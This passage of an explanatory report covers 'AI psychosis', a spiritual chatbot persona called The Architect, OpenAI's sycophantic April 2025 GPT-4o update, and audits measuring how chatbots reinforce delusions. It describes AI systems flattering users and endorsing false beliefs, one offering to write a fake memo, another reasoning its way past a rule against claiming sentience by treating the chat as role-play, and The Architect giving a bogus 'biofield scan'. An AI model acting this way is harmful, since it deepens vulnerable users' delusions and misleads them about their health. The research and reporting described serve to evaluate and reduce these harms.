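John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that what his colleagues find in emergency departments and outpatient clinics "seems very different" from the cases in the press. His remark is a reason not to assume the press cases are typical, but doctors who don't ask about chatbots may never hear about them.

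A study called SAIPIENT may eventually provide some of the missing evidence. Pollak and his colleagues designed it to learn how people use AI for spiritual and philosophical exploration, what they experience, and what distinguishes helpful cases from harmful ones. In his 2026 survey of spiritual AI products, Pollak wrote that the study was in its analysis phase and that the early picture was "interesting and strange", but he gave no results.

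### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

A person can come to harm without being psychotic. Treasure interviewed a British father, William, who took YouTube's recommendations and glitches on his phone for messages from a higher force. He saw an advertisement for a holiday as another sign, and when his employer refused him unpaid leave, he quit his job and went. Nothing spiritually significant happened on the trip, and when Treasure met him he was looking to his phone for further signs about what to do next. She includes him among people with technological spiritual beliefs but no signs of psychosis. If a follower of The Architect made a similar decision, a search for cases of "AI psychosis" would miss it.

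Pollak, who spends much of his working life reading conversations that ended very badly, reaches a related conclusion. He thinks it is a big mistake to study delusions in isolation, because the same psychological processes operate in any conversation with a chatbot. He sees the severe cases as the "pathological tail end" of something much broader, a good deal of which may be harmless or valuable. This is plausible, but it rests on the same anecdotes as the other claims, and only a study of ordinary users could show how common the severe cases are.

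In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, the philosophers Nielsen and Osler (2026) object to the label. Psychiatrists distinguish disorders by their whole pattern of symptoms, and the subject of a delusion is a poor guide to that pattern. Someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatments. It would be a mistake to group patients by that belief, or because they all talk about ChatGPT. Delusions about machines are also old. An 1810 account describes James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him.

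Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, agree that this is probably not a new disorder, but they note that chatbots converse with people, while books and films don't. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, count this difference among the arguments for recognising a separate condition. In the reported cases, the chatbot helped to build the delusion turn by turn. The symptoms also look unusual. Delusions dominate, hallucinations are rare, and people who withdraw from friends and family become intensely sociable with the chatbot.

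Au Yeung and colleagues see mostly practical advantages in a separate diagnosis. Doctors would have a reason to ask about chatbot use, as they already ask about drugs, and regulators could track harm as they track the side effects of medicines. They suggest the greatest benefit may be pressure on AI companies and regulators to address the harm. But they also note that some cases may already fit the existing category of acute and transient psychotic disorder, and that the phrase "AI psychosis" implies a cause that nobody has established. They leave open whether there should be a separate diagnosis.

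Causation is harder to establish. Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis in otherwise healthy people, clinics should be seeing far more cases, given how many people use chatbots. They think it more likely that chatbots aggravate existing problems, and that vulnerable people may seek out more intense conversations. Morrin and colleagues likewise think the evidence so far shows that chatbots reinforce delusions, not that they cause new cases of schizophrenia.

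The argument from numbers is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. At an invented rate of one new case a year for every 100,000 users, chatbots would cause 8,000 cases a year among 800 million users. Spread across the world's hospitals, these would be easy to overlook, particularly if few doctors asked patients about chatbot use.

Nielsen and Osler also worry about labelling people who aren't ill. Companies design chatbots to win trust and affection, so a user who becomes attached to one is responding much as the designers intended. Filmgoers who mourn a character aren't considered psychotic either. A frightening label could also stop users from telling a relative or doctor about an experience that is starting to go wrong.

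Nielsen and Osler describe a danger that doesn't depend on false beliefs, which they call existential drift. Other people keep our sense of reality in order partly by disagreeing with us. A chatbot can feel like another person while having no view of its own, so a user may feel part of a shared world while drifting into a private one.

The Architect doesn't fit neatly into this theory or the diagnostic manuals, because its users aren't always alone with it. Pollak describes a tour of sacred sites in Britain that Grant led in May 2026, on which paying participants gathered around a phone to consult the chatbot. The World Health Organization's manual excludes beliefs that are normal in a person's culture from its definition of a delusion, and belief in past lives is ordinary in groups like this. A struggling member may make friends in the group who notice that something is wrong, but those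 friends also came to consult the chatbot and may be slow to tell anyone to stop using it.

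## What did OpenAI do, and what happened when The Architect left ChatGPT?

### The April 2025 update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and by Sunday it was clear that the update had gone wrong. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

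OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the same week, blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. During post-training, OpenAI scores the model's replies on accuracy, safety, whether users like them and other criteria, and decides how much each score counts. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked useful on their own, together weakened the influence of the main score that had been holding sycophancy in check.

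For example, suppose a frank reply gets 8 out of 10 on the main score and 5 for user approval, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If the main score counts for 90% of the total, the frank reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the ratings of both replies are the same as before.

OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so a model trained to earn approval would naturally do well in it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand thought the new version "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI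 launched the update anyway because of the good test results, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat personality problems in its models as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help users who enjoy flattery at first but later regret it, but it would do less for someone like Grant, who was still enthusiastic a month later.

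The withdrawn update can't explain The Architect by itself. OpenAI finished rolling it back around 29 April, and Grant's awakening message came on 12 May. He told Evans that he had used ChatGPT heavily for the two weeks before that, so he may have used the withdrawn version for the first day or two, but not on the night of the uploads.

The version that OpenAI restored had problems too. OpenAI said its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. Pollak suspects that a change to ChatGPT's memory also contributed to that spring's wave of awakened personas. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

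### The suspension

In late May 2025, OpenAI suspended The Architect, citing its terms in a notice. According to Wright's WIRED report, it was back a day later, and OpenAI said the chatbot had not broken any policy.

OpenAI's rules for custom GPTs at the time did not specifically bar a chatbot from claiming to be conscious or telling people about their past lives. Builders had to make clear that users were talking to an AI unless this was obvious. They couldn't impersonate people without permission, spread disinformation, or offer tailored medical, legal or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. OpenAI's public directory also excluded chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship. A strict reviewer might have applied the general ban on misleading people to claims about consciousness or past lives, but the same reasoning would have removed many astrology and tarot chatbots.

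Grant said The Architect had revived itself below a "sentience alert line". OpenAI's rules contain no such line, and a custom GPT cannot revive itself. The model does nothing with its instructions and files until someone sends a message. Access depends on OpenAI's servers, which The Architect did not control.

A mistaken flag would also explain these events. OpenAI used automated systems, human reviewers and user reports to find custom GPTs that broke its rules, and any of these could have flagged a chatbot that was suddenly popular and making strange claims. Someone could then have reviewed it and lifted the suspension. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not specify in its statement about its policies what triggered the suspension.

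### GPT-5 and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI acknowledged on 4 August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Three days later it released GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, but so many users complained that OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers.

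On 27 October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be around 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in method could change the figure considerably.

The estimate doesn't show how many of these people became ill because of ChatGPT. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and people with bipolar disorder can also become manic or psychotic. If such people use ChatGPT, some of their symptoms will appear in its logs. Still, the estimate indicates how often ChatGPT's response to someone in that state could matter.

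At the same time, OpenAI announced improvements to GPT-5, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. In OpenAI's own test of over 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the revised model gave acceptable replies 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5. OpenAI had released that earlier version in August as less sycophantic, but it still responded badly in most of the test conversations.

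GPT-4o remained available to paying users until 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawsuits have alleged GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking, and that 42 US states have demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs".

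### Did the newer models behave better?

Independent tests support OpenAI's claim that its later models reinforce delusions less, but they also found many remaining problems. One test, the April 2026 audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, is unusual because it used ChatGPT itself. Most researchers use the developer interface, which lets other software send text to a model without going through the ChatGPT app. This is cheaper, but it isn't what ordinary users see.

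The team chose 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic or grandiose ideas, and home-made scientific theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. The researchers tested each opening message with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the developer interface, for 56 conversations in total. In the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied the messages between the two models by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, including disagreement and referral to outside help, and rated how strong each behaviour was.

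In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as GPT-5. In a conversation about contaminated vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake internal response denying everything. GPT-5 still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per reply and was more likely to flatter the user than to disagree.

The two models referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. Later referrals are probably more useful, since a false belief has had more time to develop by then. But GPT-5 didn't always keep track of what was happening. In one conversation, the user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, all while continuing to type, and GPT-5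 responded encouragingly throughout.

The same model could behave very differently outside ChatGPT. Through the developer interface, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as it did in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times more often. GPT-5 was somewhat worse in ChatGPT, but the difference was smaller. In August 2025, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the developer interface. In early October, the same test gave roughly the reverse. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October, which may be the reason.

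Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (their scores had a correlation of 0.41). The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT is still large enough to take seriously, especially as it held up when an AI model did the grading instead. The tests are weaker evidence about The Architect in May 2025, because the researchers tested GPT-4o in October, after months of possible changes, and didn't test custom GPTs or ChatGPT's memory.

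For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used real conversations instead of simulated ones. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm. Most of the excerpts were from chats with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. After each message from the person, the researchers gave a model the real conversation so far and had it write the next reply. They then returned to the original transcript, so a model never continued from its own answers. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, and its judgements matched those of human annotators about 78% of the time.

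The researchers found delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, in 86.2% of the original replies they scored for it. It appeared in 50.3% of GPT-4o's new replies and 15.6% of those from GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. The fall from 86.2% to 15.6% exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and even an identical model would probably have done better on a second attempt. It is fairer to compare the two sets of new replies, where GPT-5.4's rate was about a third of GPT-4o's. That is close to the ratio in the audit, although the two studies tested different versions of GPT-5 and measured different things.

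GPT-4o was a step backwards on this measure from the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3%. Other companies' models varied widely too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, and one version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored about 70%.

Adding 100 earlier messages to a conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how the chatbot had behaved in those messages. Many people in the case reports exchanged thousands of messages, so a test with 20 messages may well understate the risk. The replay also left out ChatGPT's memory and its standing instructions, which could have made the original conversations worse.

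Moore and colleagues found that a version of Alibaba's Qwen, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story the user's love made it alive. A model can easily get around a rule against claiming consciousness if it can treat its character as exempt. The Architect comes with a character already written, and neither study tested a chatbot like that.

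OpenAI and Google helped to fund *DelusionEval*. The results aren't especially favorable to either company, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models were among the best performers, so a replication without funding from either company would be useful.

### Orion and Gaia

In the summer of 2025, Grant told WIRED that he would put The Architect on Orion, his encrypted messaging platform, in October, partly to avoid further trouble with OpenAI. Subscribers would pay for "different levels of mirror recursion", at prices he hadn't yet set. The Architect produced a reply in favor of the plan that included the line "Because on Orion, I don't need to hide".

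Pollak describes a move to Orion, with a ceremonial live launch in spring 2026, followed by a move to Gaia. But the dates suggest that Gaia came first. Prime Video's page for the Gaia interview series *Open Minds* (2025) lists an episode in which Grant and the host talk to "The Architect+", just before an episode dated 26 November 2025. By January 2026, the notes for Just Tap In included a link for joining Gaia to use Architect+, and listed chapters about an "Emergency Migration" to Gaia and a "Breath Transfer" ceremony in Egypt. Moving a chatbot persona normally means copying its instructions and files and connecting them to a model on the new service.

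By May 2026 people were using both versions, which were separate products. A user who asked the Orion version for the "Oracle Mode" available on Gaia got several replies explaining that a search had found no reference to it.

Gaia charges $13.99 a month or $119 a year for membership, and $299 a year for a higher tier called Gaia+. Its app is rated for ages 13 and over. According to Pollak, the plans now include unlimited questions to Gaia's own chatbot and a separate allowance for Architect+. Gaia claims members sent its AI guides more than two million prompts in the first 60 days of testing, but that figure doesn't show how many people used Architect+.

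It isn't clear which model either version runs on. AwakeningApp, another spiritual product in Pollak's survey, discloses in its terms that it uses ChatGPT. When a user asked in May 2026 whether the two versions of The Architect were connected, a reply from Architect+ called them mirrors from "different breath lineages, not linked systems", which doesn't identify a model.

There is little public evidence about safeguards. In *My first chat with Orion Architect was AMAZING!* (2026), an admiring user's transcript, the chatbot offers a "biofield scan" and reports an overloaded liver and mildly depleted kidneys. A text conversation can't reveal either, but someone with real symptoms might take the result seriously. One transcript can't show how often this happens, or what either version would do if a user seemed suicidal or manic.

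Leaving ChatGPT could make the chatbot's behaviour better or worse. A company that uses a model through the developer interface doesn't automatically get every protection in the ChatGPT app. The audit's GPT-4o results suggest that losing those protections could matter a lot, but its GPT-5 results suggest that it might not. A newer model might also be more willing to contradict users than the GPT-4o of spring 2025. But Grant or Gaia could write instructions that encourage the old style, and subscribers who joined to talk to an oracle might well complain if it became more sceptical.

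Grant also uses The Architect on the trips he sells. The May 2026 tour of Britain included private morning access to Stonehenge, visits to Glastonbury Tor and the Chalice Well, and chanting on Arthur's Seat, a hill in Edinburgh. In the footage Pollak describes, the chatbot gives the group instructions for rituals. Grant is advertising another trip, to see the 2027 eclipse in Egypt, with the line "This isn't a trip. It's an initiation."

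Declining an instruction on such a tour is harder than closing a browser tab, because participants have paid to be there, the people around them take the chatbot seriously, and its maker is leading the event.

When The Architect ran only as a custom GPT, OpenAI supplied the model, set the rules and could switch the chatbot off, as it did for a day in May 2025. On Orion, Grant controls both the chatbot and the platform, and on Gaia he shares responsibility with the company that sells the subscriptions. Any company that supplies the underlying model can still impose conditions, but to enforce them it must find out what the chatbot tells people. Orion's encryption may make that harder for outsiders, although the system running the chatbot must be able to read a question to answer it.

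Pollak expects regulators and safety test designers to overlook spiritual chatbots. He suggests running the existing mental health tests on these products and comparing the results with those of general chatbots. Testers of Architect+ would need access to the paid service and would have to repeat the tests whenever Gaia changed the model.
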